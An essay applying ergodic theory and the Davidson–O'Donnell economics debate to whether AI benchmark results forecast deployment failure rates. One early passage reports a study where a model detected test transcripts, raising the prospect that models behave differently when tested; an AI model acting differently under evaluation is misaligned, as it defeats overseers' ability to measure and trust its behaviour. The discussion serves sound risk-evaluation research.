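# Can benchmark frequencies forecast deployment risk in a nonergodic environment?

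## From test results to deployment risk

Before releasing an AI system, a company usually runs it on a set of test tasks and uses the number of failures to judge how often the system will fail once people rely on it. Developers call a standard set of such tasks a benchmark. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, companies and governments rely partly on such tests when making highly consequential decisions about releasing a model. This means inferring future frequencies from past ones, and economists have long disputed when that inference is legitimate.

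Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out computer tasks by itself, completes 3,000 test tasks without a serious failure, such as wiping a customer's records or paying an invoice to a fraudster. The developer then releases the agent, and people use it a million times a day for a year, or 365 million times in total. What can we conclude about that year from the test results?

Even if the 3,000 test tasks are a fair random sample of the agent's uses, passing all of them is weak evidence that serious failures will be rare in deployment. An agent that fails seriously once in 100,000 uses has a 97 per cent chance of passing every test, but at a million uses a day it will fail about ten times a day. If it fails once in 10,000 uses, it still has a 74 per cent chance of passing every test, and it will fail about a hundred times a day. A clean record does count against higher failure rates, since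 the usual upper bound at 95 per cent confidence is about one failure in a thousand uses. But all these figures assume that the year's uses come from the same distribution as the test tasks, and nothing in the test results shows that they do.

The benchmark frequency is the share of test trials in which a system shows a given behaviour, here zero out of 3,000. Deployment risk is how often the system will fail over its whole period of real use, and how harmful those failures will be. The definition includes harm because counting failures alone would give a misdirected email the same weight as a destroyed hospital database.

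### Three steps from the tests to the year

The *sampling* step goes from the trials the tester ran to the whole evaluation distribution, the mix of inputs and conditions from which the tester draws trials. Even if that mix is exactly right, 3,000 draws may miss the tasks on which the agent would have failed. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study of large language models (LLMs), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) point out that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of missing it is about 90 per cent. In the year of the running example, a failure that rare would happen about 36 times.

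The *representativeness* step goes from the evaluation distribution to the deployment distribution on release day, which is the mix of inputs and conditions that the system meets in real use. Testers often pick difficult or hostile prompts because these expose failures quickly, so the resulting failure frequency is a poor guide to ordinary use. Benchmarks can also understate risk. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which language models adjusted to sound warm or empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models.

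A model may also recognise a test and behave differently in it. Williams and colleagues had a language model sort transcripts into tests and genuine conversations. It labelled as tests at least 98.9 per cent of the transcripts from every conventional type of test, and 5.4 per cent of the genuine conversations. This suggests that a model nearly always has the opportunity to behave differently in tests, but detecting a test when asked does not by itself show that its behaviour changes.

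*Persistence* is the step from release day to the whole period of use. Williams and colleagues write that "usage distributions are not fixed", because new applications, world events, other companies' new tools and the seasons all change what people ask of a system. They therefore treat their forecasts as conditional on the traffic they sampled. In the running example, the developer might connect the agent to a payment service in month three, or fraudsters might discover wording that fools it in month seven.

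Statisticians call a difference between the evaluation and deployment distributions "distribution shift." The difference may exist on release day (a failure of representativeness) or develop months later (a failure of persistence), so a forecaster who reports only "distribution shift" has not said which failure occurred.

A line of algebra shows why the distinction matters. Let *f* be the benchmark frequency, *p* the failure rate over the whole evaluation distribution, *q* the failure rate on release day, and *r* the share of uses that end in failure over the whole year. Then

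*r* − *f* = (*p* − *f*) + (*q* − *p*) + (*r* − *q*).

The three brackets are the errors of sampling, representativeness and persistence. More trials from the same evaluation distribution reduce only the sampling error, *p* − *f*. In an invented example, *p* is 1 in 100,000, *q* is 5 in 100,000 and *r* is 20 in 100,000. The year then brings 73,000 serious failures, while a forecast based on *p* would have been 3,650. A tester who ran three million trials instead of 3,000 would have seen about 30 failures and estimated *p* fairly well, but would still have underestimated the year's failures by a factor of about twenty. The errors can also have opposite signs. Williams and colleagues observe that different sources of error in their own forecasts can partly cancel, so a forecast may be about right even if more than one of its assumptions was wrong.

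Anyone with complete records can calculate *r* once the year is over. It is harder to tell whether anything knowable on release day determines *r*, even approximately, and answering that requires some terms from probability theory.

### Paths and two kinds of average

A stochastic process is a rule that assigns probabilities to whole histories of outcomes, not only to single outcomes. Imagine somebody who throws a fair die once a minute for ever. The rule for that die gives a probability to every stretch of the record: three sixes in a row, for instance, have a probability of 1 in 216. One complete record, a particular endless list of faces, is a path. (Economists often write "realization" for the same thing.)

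*From the Ergodic Hypothesis in Physics to the Ergodic Axiom in Economics* (Kirstein, 2015) describes two ways to measure how often a die shows a six. In the first, many people throw once each. As the number of people grows, the share of sixes approaches the ensemble average, the average over many parallel paths at one moment. In the second, one person throws repeatedly, and the share of sixes approaches the time average, the average along one path over a long period. Let *X*ₜ be 1 if throw *t* is a six and 0 otherwise. The ensemble average at moment *t* is the expected value of *X*ₜ. The time average is the value that (*X*₁ + *X*₂ + … + *X*ₙ)/*n* approaches as *n* grows. For an ordinary die, both averages are one sixth.

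*Time vs. Ensemble Averages for Nonstationary Time Series* (2008) explains that an ensemble consists of reruns of an identical experiment, whereas economics and finance have only one historical series. The 3,000 test tasks resemble an ensemble, since each is a short trial that starts afresh. The year of deployment is more like the historical series, because nobody can rerun it to see how else it might have gone. The million people who use the agent every day don't make up an ensemble either, because they are all exposed to the same news, software updates and fraudsters.

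Whether one kind of average can substitute for the other depends on the process. It helps if the outcomes are independent, meaning that knowing some of them does not change the probabilities of the rest. Throws of a die are independent, but an AI agent's failures may well not be, because one faulty update can cause thousands of them in an afternoon.

A process is stationary if its probabilities do not depend on the date. The exact condition, given in *Agentic Information Theory* (2025), is that a run of outcomes of any length has the same probability whenever it begins. Filing a little off one face of the die every night makes the process nonstationary, though the throws remain independent. A stationary process can also have dependent outcomes. In an example of Kirstein's, the first outcome is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and every later outcome copies the one before. This process is stationary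 because, before the first outcome is known, 0 and 1 are equally likely on every date.

A stationary process is ergodic if, for any quantity, the time average along almost every path equals the ensemble average. "Almost every" excludes paths whose total probability is zero, such as a fair coin landing heads forever. Intuitively, all paths of an ergodic process have the same statistical properties. Kirstein's copying process is not ergodic because its ensemble average is one half, while each path is all zeros or all ones.

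Coins give a less extreme case. If a large crowd of people each toss a fair coin repeatedly, about half of them will see heads on any given toss. Each person will also see heads on half of their own tosses in the long run, so the two averages agree. They differ for a mixture that *Way More Than the Sum of Their Parts* (2025) analyses, in which half the coins in a bag land heads a quarter of the time and the other half land heads three quarters of the time. Suppose each person draws one coin from such a bag and keeps tossing it. Before the draw, the chance of heads on any toss is one half, and about half the crowd will still see heads on any given toss. But each person will see heads on either a quarter or three quarters of their own tosses in the long run, so the average across the crowd, called the ensemble average, is correct for the crowd but not for any single coin.

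The bag example is stationary, which shows that a process can be nonergodic even when its probabilities never change. The term is also reasonably used for processes whose probabilities do change, such as the filed die. The two create different problems for a forecaster. The bag has a fixed long-run frequency that the forecaster does not know at the start, whereas the filed die's recorded frequency comes from rolls made before filing changed its probabilities.

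### Two opposed answers

On one view, frequencies such as a clean test record are the best evidence there is, and the remedy for their faults is more and better data. A developer has to decide whether to release the agent, and expert judgement about the coming year also draws on the past, usually in a form that is harder to check. A forecast based on frequencies can be publicly shown to be wrong, which Williams and colleagues consider a central merit of their method. They take a uniform sample of recent real conversations, have the unreleased model write the next reply in each, count the misbehaviours, and repeat the count on real conversations after release. Across three releases of OpenAI's models, the predicted and measured rates correlated strongly, which would be hard to explain if past traffic carried no information about later behaviour. However, this result comes from closely related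 models over a matter of months, and Williams and colleagues warn against treating it as evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in a model's capabilities.

The opposite view holds that if the process is nonergodic, no amount of past data will help. In *Can future systemic financial risks be quantified?*, written after the 2008 financial crash, the economist Paul Davidson argues that a reliable probability for future events would require a random sample from the future. Since nobody can draw one, forecasters use a sample from the past and must assume that the two are equivalent, which Davidson calls the ergodic axiom. He accepts this assumption for eclipses but not for economic processes, where people's decisions create the future. In *A Response to John Kay's Essay on the State of Economics*, published by the Institute for New Economic Thinking, he concludes that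 past frequencies in a nonergodic system give no statistically reliable estimate of future probabilities. On his account, a larger sample would not help because it would still come from the past.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, extend the argument to machine learning. They point out that a low error rate in tests supports a claim about later performance only if the test data and the deployment data come from one fixed distribution. They argue that this condition is never met for human intelligence and the environment in which it operates.

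The point about guarantees is sound, but a forecast without a guarantee can still be accurate, because the mix of tasks can change while the failure rate stays roughly the same. Landgrebe and Smith also write as though nonergodicity and distribution shift were the same thing, but either can occur without the other. If a developer tests an agent only in English and then deploys it worldwide, the distribution shifts immediately, even if the world is ergodic. The bag of coins is nonergodic, although the chance of heads, calculated before a coin is drawn, is the same on every toss.

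The value of the 3,000 clean trials therefore depends on which step fails and how. If the problem is sampling, more trials will fix it. If the trials are unrepresentative, the developer needs different ones, which real traffic from an earlier model can partly supply. Failures of persistence vary more. If use drifts slowly, a developer who keeps recording outcomes after release can revise the forecast. But revision may come too late if people give the agent riskier work because it has done well so far, or if a single error destroys something irreplaceable. In those cases, three million clean trials under the old conditions could leave the developer no better prepared than 3,000.

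## Davidson's ergodic axiom and the dispute over it

The American economist Paul Samuelson borrowed the word "ergodic" from physics well before Davidson made it the name of an axiom. In a 1968 paper, reprinted in 1969, Samuelson recalled what he and other theorists had believed when he was twenty. Classical economists, he wrote in a passage Kirstein quotes at length, believed in a long-run equilibrium that does not depend on initial conditions. He named this belief the "ergodic hypothesis" by analogy with statistical mechanics, which derives the behaviour of a gas from averages over its molecules. In such a model, an economy that starts with a glut of money and one that starts with a shortage end up in the same state if they run for long enough. Samuelson said the hypothesis was attractive because, if the starting point mattered forever, economics would belong to history rather than science.

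Samuelson was describing models whose eventual behavior doesn't depend on where they began, whereas the usual definition compares a time average with an ensemble average. The two ideas are closely related. In Kirstein's copying process, every outcome repeats the first, so a path's time average depends on its start. Kirstein also traces how the idea reached economics. Josiah Willard Gibbs, a founder of statistical mechanics, taught Edwin Wilson, who taught Samuelson at Harvard. By Kirstein's account, physicists had used the hypothesis to simplify their mathematics, and it came to be an assumption that economists no longer noticed they were making.

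Davidson attacked that assumption. He was a leading post-Keynesian, one of the economists who think the mainstream has lost what was most original in John Maynard Keynes. In a 1982–83 paper he criticized the theory of rational expectations, which supposes that people's estimates of probabilities match the objective probabilities that govern future events. In *Is Probability Theory Relevant for Uncertainty?* (1991), he extended the criticism to theories in which people act on merely subjective probabilities, and argued that in many important situations people face "true" uncertainty about the consequences of their choices. In 1996 he wrote that most mainstream economists, following Samuelson and Robert Lucas, accepted a predetermined reality as a universal truth. After the crash of 2008 he turned to finance. In a perfectly efficient market everyone can calculate what they will be able to repay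 and nobody defaults, so a theory built on the ergodic axiom rules out a wave of defaults.

It is doubtful that Samuelson held the view Davidson attributed to him. O'Donnell, an Australian economist and Davidson's most persistent critic, objects that Samuelson and Lucas both admitted their models were unreal, which they would be unlikely to say of something they considered a universal truth. In the passage Kirstein quotes, Samuelson does call his model "oversimplified". In *The unit root problem*, Nasir and Morgan (2018) take a middle position. They find that Samuelson was usually careful about the limits of his assumptions, but they think his textbooks gave less careful economists a template without that caution.

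Davidson's own definition of ergodicity is statistical. *What Makes Economists So Sure of Themselves, Anyway?* distinguishes time statistics from space statistics, which correspond to time averages and ensemble averages but also include other measures, such as standard deviations. If a process is ergodic, the two kinds of statistics coincide for an infinite path. For a finite path, they differ by random errors that tend to disappear as observations accumulate. An economist who assumes ergodicity can treat the future as the "statistical shadow" of past and current data.

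His standard example of a system that can properly be treated this way is the solar system. Astronomers predict eclipses to within a few seconds, and he writes in his reply to Kay for INET that nothing Congress, the United Nations or environmentalists do will alter the date of the next one. The actions of governments and investors, however, do alter next year's prices.

### The argument in five steps

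Davidson did not number his premises, but his case comes down to five statements:

1. To make a statistically reliable forecast, a forecaster needs a sample from the future.
2. Nobody can draw such a sample.
3. A sample from the past can stand in for it only if the process that produces the events is ergodic.
4. Many economic processes are not ergodic.
5. For those processes, past frequencies give no reliable probabilities of future events.

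The demand for a sample from the future makes sense only for forecasts that rest on statistics alone. Astronomers don't need such a sample because they calculate eclipses from the laws of motion and the present positions of the sun, earth and moon. Most economic forecasters have a record of outcomes but no comparable theory of what produces them. The same is true of anyone who counts an AI system's failures without being able to derive them from its design.

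The word "only" makes the third statement too strong. The person who drew one coin from the mixed bag is watching a nonergodic process, but can still forecast that coin's later tosses very well from a long record of its earlier ones.

Davidson relies a good deal on other economists to support his claim that many economic processes are nonergodic. He quotes Robert Solow, a mainstream economist and Nobel laureate, who wrote in 1985 that much of what economists observe cannot be treated as a stationary process "without straining credulity". Davidson takes stationarity to be necessary for ergodicity, so he reads Solow's remark as support for his claim. Davies (2002), in *Two Cheers for This Year's Nobel Prize*, offers a mechanism. He writes that most processes with positive feedback are nonergodic, and that most economic processes of interest have a lot of it. Suppose that each new customer tends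 to choose whichever of two rival firms already has more customers. Early luck may then decide which firm ends up with nearly the whole market, and if history ran again the other firm might win. An observer who saw only one history could easily mistake the stable market share for a law.

Davidson wrote about markets and did not himself apply his argument to AI systems, where it would run as follows. A reliable forecast of an AI system's failures would need a sample from its deployment, which the developer cannot have before release. Test results can stand in for that sample only if the tests and the deployment belong to one ergodic process. Many deployments do not meet this condition, because users, fraudsters and the developer keep changing the circumstances in which the system works. For those deployments, the benchmark frequency is not a reliable estimate of the probability of failure.

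Davidson's argument applies imperfectly to benchmarks. His forecaster has a record of the same economy at an earlier date, but a tester who invents difficult prompts has a record based on inputs that didn't come from real use. The tester's forecast may therefore be wrong on release day, before anything has changed. The argument fits better when the test inputs come from earlier traffic, as in the method of Williams and colleagues. Those inputs are a sample from the past, though they may not remain representative.

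### Routine and crucial decisions

Davidson argued that economies differ from solar systems in this respect because of the kind of decision that people make. His 1991 paper separates routine decisions, where ergodic conditions might hold, from crucial ones, where they probably do not. The idea of a crucial decision came from the English economist George Shackle.

A crucial decision changes the conditions under which later decisions are made. Suppose a company spends all its capital on a railway into a remote valley. If the line fails, the company cannot recover the money and try again. If it succeeds, towns grow up along the track, rents rise, and rivals plan their own lines, so the next company to consider a railway there faces conditions that the first one created. The first company therefore has no series of repeated trials in which to count successes, and records of railways elsewhere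 help only as far as the other valleys were similar. A household that buys bread, by contrast, faces almost the same choice each week and can learn a good deal from past weeks.

Davidson describes a future of this kind as "transmutable or creative". What people, unions, cartels and governments do today may permanently change which outcomes are possible, often without their realizing it. Davidson sees George Soros's "reflexivity", the idea that what traders think about a market changes the market, as another form of the same point. He adds that such changes can also happen without deliberate human action, so his case does not rest entirely on free choice.

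If actions can create new outcomes, a list of possible outcomes drawn up today may be incomplete. Leonard Savage, the statistician whose 1954 book set out the standard theory of decisions under subjective probability, saw this difficulty in his own work. His theory requires a person to list the available acts and their consequences in advance, which he compared to the proverb "look before you leap". He granted that people often do not know all the consequences and prefer to cross a bridge when they come to it, and he thought it preposterous to carry the first proverb to extremes. Davidson emphasizes these admissions because he considers keeping one's options open the sensible response to true uncertainty and the main reason why people hold money.

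Davidson wrote that the future is uncertain in some dimensions but not necessarily in all, and he granted that some economic processes look ergodic for short periods. This second point matters more than he recognized, because someone forecasting next month may only need the old frequencies to hold for a short period. That person would need to know how long such periods usually last, and neither accepting nor rejecting the axiom answers that question.

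### Keynes, Knight and Taleb

Davidson presented all this as Keynes's view, restated in later vocabulary. In a 1937 article, Keynes wrote that there was no scientific basis for calculating any probability for certain future matters: "We simply do not know." Two years later he criticised Jan Tinbergen, a Dutch pioneer in the statistical estimation of economic relationships, objecting that the economic environment is not homogeneous over time. Davidson reads this objection as a claim that economic series are not stationary, and hence not ergodic.

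Keynes never used the word "ergodic". Rosser (2015), in *Reconsidering ergodicity and fundamental uncertainty*, notes that both sides accept this. Davidson's explanation is that mathematicians in Moscow were still developing the theory when Keynes wrote *The General Theory*, his main work, so he could not have used its terms. O'Donnell answers that what Keynes gave up was the assumption of perfect knowledge, and that nobody needs ergodic theory to describe that step. He also accuses Davidson of misquoting the 1937 article, and of having done so more than once. Olesen (2016), in *Was Paul Davidson right in using the ENE-approach?*, quotes Davidson's reply, which is that Keynes had to reject both the nineteenth-century assumption of perfect knowledge and the twentieth-century belief that actuarial calculation could tame the future. ("ENE" is O'Donnell's abbreviation for "ergodic/nonergodic".)

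Davidson combines two complaints that Keynes kept separate, that the data are nonhomogeneous and that "we simply do not know". If somebody files a die a little every night, its rolls are nonhomogeneous, but a person who knows how much comes off each night can still calculate tomorrow's chance of a six. Probabilities that change can therefore still be calculable, and the remark about Tinbergen does not by itself imply that "we simply do not know". Keynes's *Treatise on Probability* (1921), which Olesen also quotes, leaves the matter more open than either side does. Keynes thought that when people cannot state a probability, it may not exist, it may not be measurable on a common scale with others, it may exist but be unknown, or people may be able to determine it in principle but not always in practice. Davidson needs cases in which no probability exists, while O'Donnell needs only cases in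 which people cannot find out what it is.

Davidson's treatment of Frank Knight is harder to defend. Knight, an American economist, distinguished in 1921 between risk, which people can calculate from past frequencies and insure, and uncertainty, which they cannot. Davidson credits him in one essay with starting the discussion of true uncertainty, but in the article for INET he puts Knight among those who presuppose an ergodic economy, because Knight applied uncertainty to events that are "in a high degree unique". Davidson takes such an event to lie so far out in the tail of a fixed distribution that people might observe it once in several lifetimes.

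Davidson gives the same reading of Nassim Taleb, the former trader who popularized the term "black swan" for a rare event with enormous consequences. On this reading, a black swan is already part of the probability distribution, so its arrival doesn't mean that the world has changed. An observer who lived long enough would see such events as often as their probability implies.

Whether or not it reads Taleb correctly, Davidson's distinction separates two dangers that are easy to confuse. In the running example, a serious failure that occurs once in 10 million uses is a black swan in Davidson's sense. The 3,000 tests will almost certainly miss it, but a few tens of millions of tests on the same kinds of task would probably find it. The other danger is that fraudsters invent a new trick in month seven and the agent falls for it. No number of tests on the tasks people set before release would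 have revealed that failure.

Knight can be read differently from the way Davidson reads him. An event may be unique because nobody can say which class of cases it belongs to, and then it has no place in a distribution, even in the tail. Voss (2016), in *How should the Post Keynesian School define "Uncertainty"?*, reports O'Donnell's objection that Knight drew his line at the presence or absence of numerical probabilities, a far less demanding test than ergodicity. But Voss gives Davidson some support on the larger question of where Knight's uncertainty comes from. He reads Knight as saying that the relevant information exists but people lack the capacity to use it. On that reading, uncertainty comes from the limits of human knowledge and does not require an open future.

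### Could anybody know that a process is ergodic?

O'Donnell began his attack in *A critique of the ergodic/nonergodic approach to uncertainty* (2014). Ergodicity concerns averages over an infinite time, but every record is finite, and how an average behaves over a finite period does not show how it will behave in the limit. According to Voss, who quotes the paper at length, O'Donnell remarks that convergence might be "extremely fast" and still take 10,000 years. O'Donnell concludes that nobody can know, or even acquire probable knowledge of, whether their world is ergodic.

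The objection applies equally to a mainstream economist who assumes that reality is ergodic, a post-Keynesian who assumes that it is not, and anyone who assumes a mixture. It also damages the account of behaviour that Davidson built on the distinction. In that account, decision-makers follow the statistics in routine matters and keep their options open in crucial ones. To choose well, they must be able to tell quickly which situation they are in, since a firm that guesses wrong may go bankrupt.

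Davidson replied in 2015 that if the argument held for all theories, astronomers could not know that they were dealing with an ergodic system, yet they forecast eclipses to the minute. He asked, "Are these predictions just lucky calls?" He also warned that O'Donnell was helping free-market advocates, because a government that can know nothing about how the economy works has no good reason to intervene in it.

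In his 2016 rejoinders, O'Donnell explained that he had meant all theories in economics. Olesen judges that O'Donnell rebuts the eclipse argument "with some success". O'Donnell then tried to shift the burden of proof to Post-Keynesians. He argued that if they want to show that their explanations are better, they must show that the world is nonergodic. He called simply assuming it "victory by assumption", a phrase he borrowed from the philosopher of physics Jos Uffink.

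The eclipse example supports Davidson's case less than he thought. Astronomers predict eclipses correctly because they have a well-tested theory of what moves the earth and the moon. They never had to establish that the solar system is ergodic, so their success gives no reason to think that anyone can establish this. It does show that people can forecast reliably without an infinite record, which counts against both O'Donnell's more sweeping remarks and the idea that forecasting depends entirely on ergodicity. The warning about free markets is weaker still. A politically unwelcome conclusion may be true, and a regulator can know that banks with little capital fail more often without knowing whether the economy is ergodic.

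Voss complains that O'Donnell sets a standard no hypothesis could meet, since any hypothesis might later turn out false. He points out that we expect the sun to rise tomorrow without having watched it for ever. He also retells an apocryphal story about Frederick Mosteller, a Harvard statistician. A sceptical student threw some cheap dice a few thousand times and found too many fives and sixes. Mosteller told him to keep throwing, because the law of large numbers would bring every face to one sixth. The frequencies did not even out, because the spots had been drilled into the dice and the holes had shifted the centre of gravity.

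Voss takes the story to show that ergodic processes need ideal conditions, but a lopsided die is as ergodic as a fair one. It just has different probabilities, which the student would have estimated more accurately the longer he threw. The story is better evidence that finite records can refute a definite claim, since his few thousand throws refuted the claim that each face has a probability of one sixth. O'Donnell is wrong if he means to deny this. But the claim that a process is ergodic sets no limit on how long the averages take to settle, so a record that has not settled yet can never refute it. O'Donnell is therefore right about ergodicity itself, but the objection does not hold against narrower claims like the one about the die.

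### What Davidson meant by the word

O'Donnell also accuses Davidson of using two conflicting definitions, and Davidson's writings do contain two. In his technical passages, he calls a process ergodic if its time statistics and space statistics coincide. Elsewhere, especially when writing for a wider public, he calls a system ergodic if its future is predetermined and human action cannot change it.

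A fair coin shows that ergodicity and predetermination are different things. Its tosses are ergodic, yet nothing that happens today settles how it will land next week. Kirstein's copying process is nonergodic, even though its first outcome determines everything that follows. Álvarez and Ehnts (2016) similarly write in *Samuelson and Davidson on ergodicity* that it is confusing to call anything in a stochastic world "predetermined".

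A charitable reading of Davidson answers the fair-coin objection. When he says that the future is predetermined, he often seems to mean that the probabilities are, and he does write of "unchanging objective conditional probability functions". The bag of mixed coins remains a problem, because its probabilities never change either, yet the process is nonergodic. Davidson's informal definition of nonergodicity covers processes whose rules change but misses those whose rules are fixed and whose paths settle on different averages. For a developer, an example of the kind it misses would be a system that turns out safe with one set of early customers and dangerous with another, even though nobody changes anything afterwards.

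Rosser tries to mediate and finds valid points on both sides. According to Olesen, Rosser holds that Keynesian uncertainty lies partly in the world and partly in our knowledge of it, but thinks Keynes himself arrived at it through the problem of nonhomogeneous data, and shares O'Donnell's worry about the infinite record. Rosser also separates concepts that Davidson tends to merge, holding that stationarity is neither necessary nor sufficient for ergodicity. A nonstationary series can be ergodic only under a wider definition than the usual one, which covers only stationary processes. If Rosser is right, Davidson cannot infer directly from Keynes's complaint about Tinbergen's data, or from Solow's remark about stationary processes, that the economy is nonergodic.

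In another 2015 article, which Olesen quotes, Davidson still insisted that Keynes saw the economy as moving from an irrevocable past into a statistically unpredictable future, and that this view required Keynes to reject the axiom. This claim covers what Keynes was committed to but not how he reached that position, and Rosser could accept it without conceding much. Nasir and Morgan find Rosser's account of the dispute balanced, but they still think that Davidson's worry applies to everyday statistical practice. Economists routinely make a series stationary because their methods require it, most often by replacing each value with the change since the previous one. They seldom ask what this removes, which may be the changes a policymaker needed to know about.

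### Models and economies

Álvarez and Ehnts want to drop the term. In economics, they write, it has become a shibboleth, a word that marks membership of a party and means little to outsiders. They argue mainly that only mathematical systems can be ergodic or nonergodic, and that an economy is not a mathematical system. The first claim matches mathematical usage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ergodic Hierarchy* (2011) introduces ergodicity as one of five properties that a dynamical system, a mathematical description of how a state changes over time, can have.

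Davidson's claim survives this objection if "the economy is nonergodic" is read as shorthand for "no ergodic model describes the economy well enough for the purpose at hand." Kirstein, who also treats ergodicity as a property of models, concludes that a proper model of an economic process should be nonergodic. This reading improves on the original claim because people can compare models with data, whereas nobody has suggested how to inspect an economy for ergodicity directly. It also makes the answer depend on the purpose, since an ergodic model might be good enough for forecasting next week's bread sales but useless for forecasting the next thirty years of railways.

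Álvarez and Ehnts's other argument concerns chaos. In a chaotic system, tiny differences between starting points grow exponentially, so precise prediction soon becomes impossible even if nothing in the system is random. Such a system can still be ergodic. In a textbook example, one doubles a number between 0 and 1, drops the whole-number part, and repeats. From almost every starting point, the sequence spends half its time below one half, so its long-run frequency is predictable. But an error of one part in a billion in the starting number doubles at every step, and after about thirty steps it is as large as the whole interval. Ergodicity therefore doesn't guarantee that anyone can predict what happens at a particular date, although Davidson's example of eclipses might suggest that it does.

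This is a fair criticism of Davidson's habit of equating "ergodic" with "predictable", but it matters less for forecasting from benchmarks. The forecaster needs to estimate how often an AI system will fail and what harm the failures will do, not in which conversation they will occur, and a chaotic system that is ergodic may have very steady frequencies. Chaos becomes a serious problem for forecasting deployment risk if a single failure can do most of the damage, because when and where that failure happens then matters as much as the failure rate.

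Álvarez and Ehnts propose replacing Davidson's distinction with one between stochastic and nonstochastic randomness, which they take from the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov. People can at least hope to forecast when randomness is stochastic, because probabilities describe the irregularity, but not when it is nonstochastic. Mainstream theory assumes randomness is stochastic, and post-Keynesians assume it is not. This distinction is closer to Keynes's remark about having no calculable probability than anything in ergodic theory is. But O'Donnell's question still applies, because a forecaster with a finite record would have to find out which kind of randomness had produced it.

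Olesen proposes the term "repetitiveness" instead. He grants that Davidson may have got the mathematics wrong, and suspects that the dispute might never have started if Davidson had simply said that economic history does not repeat itself. The term is probably sensible for a dispute among followers of Keynes, but it is less useful to a forecaster, because "not repetitive" could describe both the mixed bag, where a longer record helps, and the filed die, where a longer record may mislead.

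### One deployment history

An evaluator who follows an AI system after its release has only one history to work from, and it is much shorter than the histories economists argue about. Suppose the agent in the running example causes ten serious failures a day throughout its first year. At least three different processes could have produced this record.

In one example, quiet spells with ten failures a day alternate with bad spells with 200 a day. A quiet spell lasts three years on average and a bad one lasts a year, and the chance of a switch is the same on every day of a spell. This process is ergodic, and its long-run average is 57.5 failures a day, since three quarters of the days are quiet. But a deployment that begins in a quiet spell has a 72 per cent chance of staying in it for the whole first year. If it does, the evaluator will record less than a fifth of the long-run rate, even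 if nothing about the environment has changed.

In another case, the first customers happen to use the agent for undemanding work, their example attracts similar customers, and the rate stays at ten a day permanently. With different first customers, it would have been 200. Like the bag of coins, this process is nonergodic, yet the evaluator's figure is an excellent forecast for this deployment.

In the third case, the rate is ten a day until a rival releases a tool that lets fraudsters attack the agent cheaply, after which the earlier figures no longer apply. The first year looks the same in all three cases, so no calculation from that year's failure counts can distinguish them.

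An evaluator therefore cannot report as a finding that the deployment is ergodic, and a critic with the same record cannot dismiss the forecast as worthless on the ground that the deployment is nonergodic. The evaluator can, however, forecast the number of failures over a fixed period. At ten failures a day, about 300 should occur in the next thirty days. If the evaluator predicts fewer than 400 and a bad spell begins on the first day, the count will reach 400 after about two days, showing that the forecast has failed. Each month in which such a forecast holds is some evidence that it will hold the next month, but not that it will hold for the next three years.

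Davidson's eclipse example can also be applied to deployment risk, though he did not intend this use. Astronomers predict eclipses well because they know what moves the earth and the moon, and an evaluator can sometimes know a little about what changes the failure rate. If the developer plans to connect the agent to a payment service in month three, the evaluator has reason to expect more costly failures from then on, even though failure counts from the first two months do not reflect that plan.

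## When past frequencies reveal future ones

The coin from the mixed bag is a counterexample to Davidson's third statement, that a past sample can stand in for a future one only if the process is ergodic. Mathematicians know fairly exactly which processes have frequencies that settle down, and many of these processes are not ergodic. But even for an ergodic process, nobody can say in general how long settling takes.

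### Birkhoff's theorem

The American mathematician George Birkhoff proved the central result in 1931. Take a stationary ergodic process, and let *X*ᵢ be 1 if use *i* of a system ends in failure and 0 otherwise. Then, with probability 1,

(*X*₁ + *X*₂ + … + *X*ₙ)/*n* → E[*X*] as *n* grows.

The left side is the observed share of failures in the first *n* uses. E[*X*] is the expected value of a single outcome, which here is the probability of failure. If you watch one path for long enough, the recorded frequency comes as close as you like to the probability and stays that close.

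For independent outcomes, Birkhoff's theorem reduces to the law of large numbers. It also allows for dependence, so failures may come in clusters or follow a weekly rhythm, and it applies to the frequencies of patterns, such as two failures in a row. *Asymptotic nonparametric statistical analysis of stationary time series* (Ryabko, 2019) defines an ergodic process as one in which the frequency of every finite pattern converges to a constant. For stationary processes, this is equivalent to the usual definition.

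If the process is stationary but not ergodic, the frequency still settles on almost every path, but different paths may settle on different values. The lecture notes *The Almost-Sure Ergodic Theorem* give the limit as E[*X* | *I*], the expected value of *X* given the invariant events. An event is invariant if deleting the first outcome from the record never changes whether the event holds. For example, "the long-run share of heads is 0.2" is invariant, but "the first toss lands heads" is not. In an ergodic process, every invariant event has probability 0 or 1, so conditioning on these events doesn't change the expected value, and almost every path has the same limit, E[*X*].

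Frequencies can settle even without stationarity. Write P(*C*, *t*) for the probability that an event *C* holds for the record from date *t* onward, where *C* may concern the next outcome or the whole remaining future. A process is asymptotically mean stationary (AMS) if the average

(P(*C*, 1) + P(*C*, 2) + … + P(*C*, *n*))/*n*

approaches a limit for every event *C*. The probabilities may vary from one date to the next, as long as their average over dates settles. Gray and Kieffer (1980), in *Asymptotically Mean Stationary Measures*, worked out necessary and sufficient conditions for the ergodic theorem to hold. As the companion notes *Ergodic Properties and Ergodic Limits* explain, being AMS is both necessary and sufficient for the most important of these convergence properties. If a process is AMS, the frequency of every event settles on almost every path. If it is not, some frequencies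 keep moving on some paths.

The AMS condition is easy to meet in some ways. Ryabko points out that adding any opening stretch to the start of a stationary ergodic process doesn't change its long-run frequencies. If an AI agent's first week of use is very atypical and everything afterwards is stationary, the first week's effect on the overall frequencies eventually fades.

### Five small processes

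Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.2 on every toss. The ensemble average and the time average are both 0.2. Because the tosses are independent, we also know how quickly the frequency settles. After 1,000 tosses, it has about a 95 per cent chance of lying between 0.175 and 0.225. A path's past frequency and the ensemble average both predict its future frequency well. People who treat a benchmark frequency as a probability of failure are usually assuming that failures behave roughly like these tosses.

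Suppose somebody picks one of two coins at random, one with a 0.2 chance of heads and the other with a 0.8 chance, and tosses it forever. The ensemble average is 0.5 on every toss, so it is off by 0.3 on every path. The past frequency of heads soon becomes a much better forecast. If ten tosses give two heads and eight tails, that result is 4,096 times as probable with the 0.2 coin as with the 0.8 coin, and the chance of heads on the next toss is about 0.2001.

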